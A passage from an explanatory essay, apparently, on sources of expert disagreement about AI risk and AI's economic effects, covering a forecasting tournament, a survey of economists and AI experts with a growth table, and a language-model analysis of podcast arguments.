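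The groups were much closer about the distant future. Both saw about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The worried group saw a 40% chance, and the skeptics a 30% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the skeptics.

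Many skeptics started from the idea, which Brooks shares, that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, which resembles Tegmark's argument about zoos. They were also more willing than the skeptics to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought that an argument that fails to persuade good forecasters is probably not strong enough. That is a reasonable worry about long arguments, since one weak step can ruin them. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years, so their record is a less reliable guide to an unprecedented event that might be 70 years away. Another commenter pointed out that predicting a break with history requires a longer argument than predicting more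 of the same.

Small changes of mind also occur in disagreements outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had collaborated with their opponents. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported that they hadn't, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but they often learned the conditions under which it held.

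A single probability can also hide what people disagree about. One person might say 20% after weighing strong evidence on both sides, while another might say it because she has hardly any evidence and 20% feels about right. A new piece of evidence should usually move the second person more than the first. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, recommends assessing the strength of the evidence for a danger separately from the strength of the evidence against it.

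### Whether economists and AI experts disagree about capability

Economists and AI experts might make different forecasts because they disagree about how capable AI will become, or about how a given level of capability would affect the economy. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the first explanation, saying that published growth forecasts differ so widely largely because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't.

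In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. About half of the AI experts worked in the AI industry and half in policy. Everyone estimated the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the economy in each case.

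On average, the economists gave a 14.0% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Their average forecasts were 47.4% for moderate progress and 38.6% for slow progress, so they expected AI to improve considerably.

The table compares the two groups' median forecasts for the United States.

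| Forecast | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2045–2049, all scenarios considered | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Annual growth, 2025–2029, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Annual growth, 2045–2049, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Unemployment in 2050, if progress is rapid | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Workers' share of output in 2050, if progress is rapid | 45% | 40% |

The difference between 3.5% and 5.3% growth matters a lot if it lasts. An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, while one growing at 5.3% doubles in about 13. But even the AI experts' median was far below the roughly 30% annual growth that some writers have discussed.

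Karger and colleagues then worked out which kind of disagreement accounted for more of the spread in experts' long-run forecasts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Ann, Ben and Cal all expect 2% growth without rapid progress. Ann and Ben both give rapid progress a 10% chance, but Ann expects it to bring 8% growth and Ben only 3%, so their overall forecasts are 2.6% and 2.1%. Cal agrees with Ben about the 3% but thinks rapid progress is 30% likely, so his forecast is 2.3%. In this example, the disagreement about economic effects changes the forecast more (0.5 percentage points) than the disagreement about capability does (0.2 points).

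Karger and colleagues likewise found that experts differed mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and that differences within each group were larger than differences between groups. So knowing that someone is an economist reveals less about her forecast than one might expect.

This doesn't fully refute the other explanation. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, so anyone forecasting growth in the late 2040s still has to guess how much AI will improve after 2030. Some of the apparent disagreement about economics could be about those later improvements. Acemoglu's forecast also depends on his doubts about AGI, whereas the surveyed economists mostly expected moderate growth even when asked to assume something close to AGI.

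### Facts, forecasts and values

Koçak and colleagues looked for the sources of disagreement in 491 episodes of Fridman's podcast. They used three language models to break down what guests said about AI into premises, and sorted these into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then compared optimists with pessimists and looked for premises that couldn't both be true.

In arguments about existential risk, 40% of the basic disagreements were about causes, such as whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones. Another 26% were about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. In arguments about jobs, 48% were about forecasts and 38% about causes. New evidence could in principle settle many of these disagreements, although some of it may arrive too late to be useful.

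The figures depend on how the models interpreted the guests. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, which suggests the extraction was reliable, but speakers didn't state more than 40% of their value premises, so the models had to infer them. A guest who, like Minsky, would welcome machines as humanity's successors might not say so unless asked.

### Whether the results apply to MIT

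None of these studies sampled MIT's faculty. The Harvard audience chose to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The institute picked its 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between its groups doesn't measure how common either view is among professors. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the especially well-known group, where Acemoglu would belong.

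He would also be hard to classify in the institute's study, because he doubts that superintelligence is near but signed the call to prohibit it. His views on rogue AI changed over about five years, so an eight-week study would not have recorded the change.
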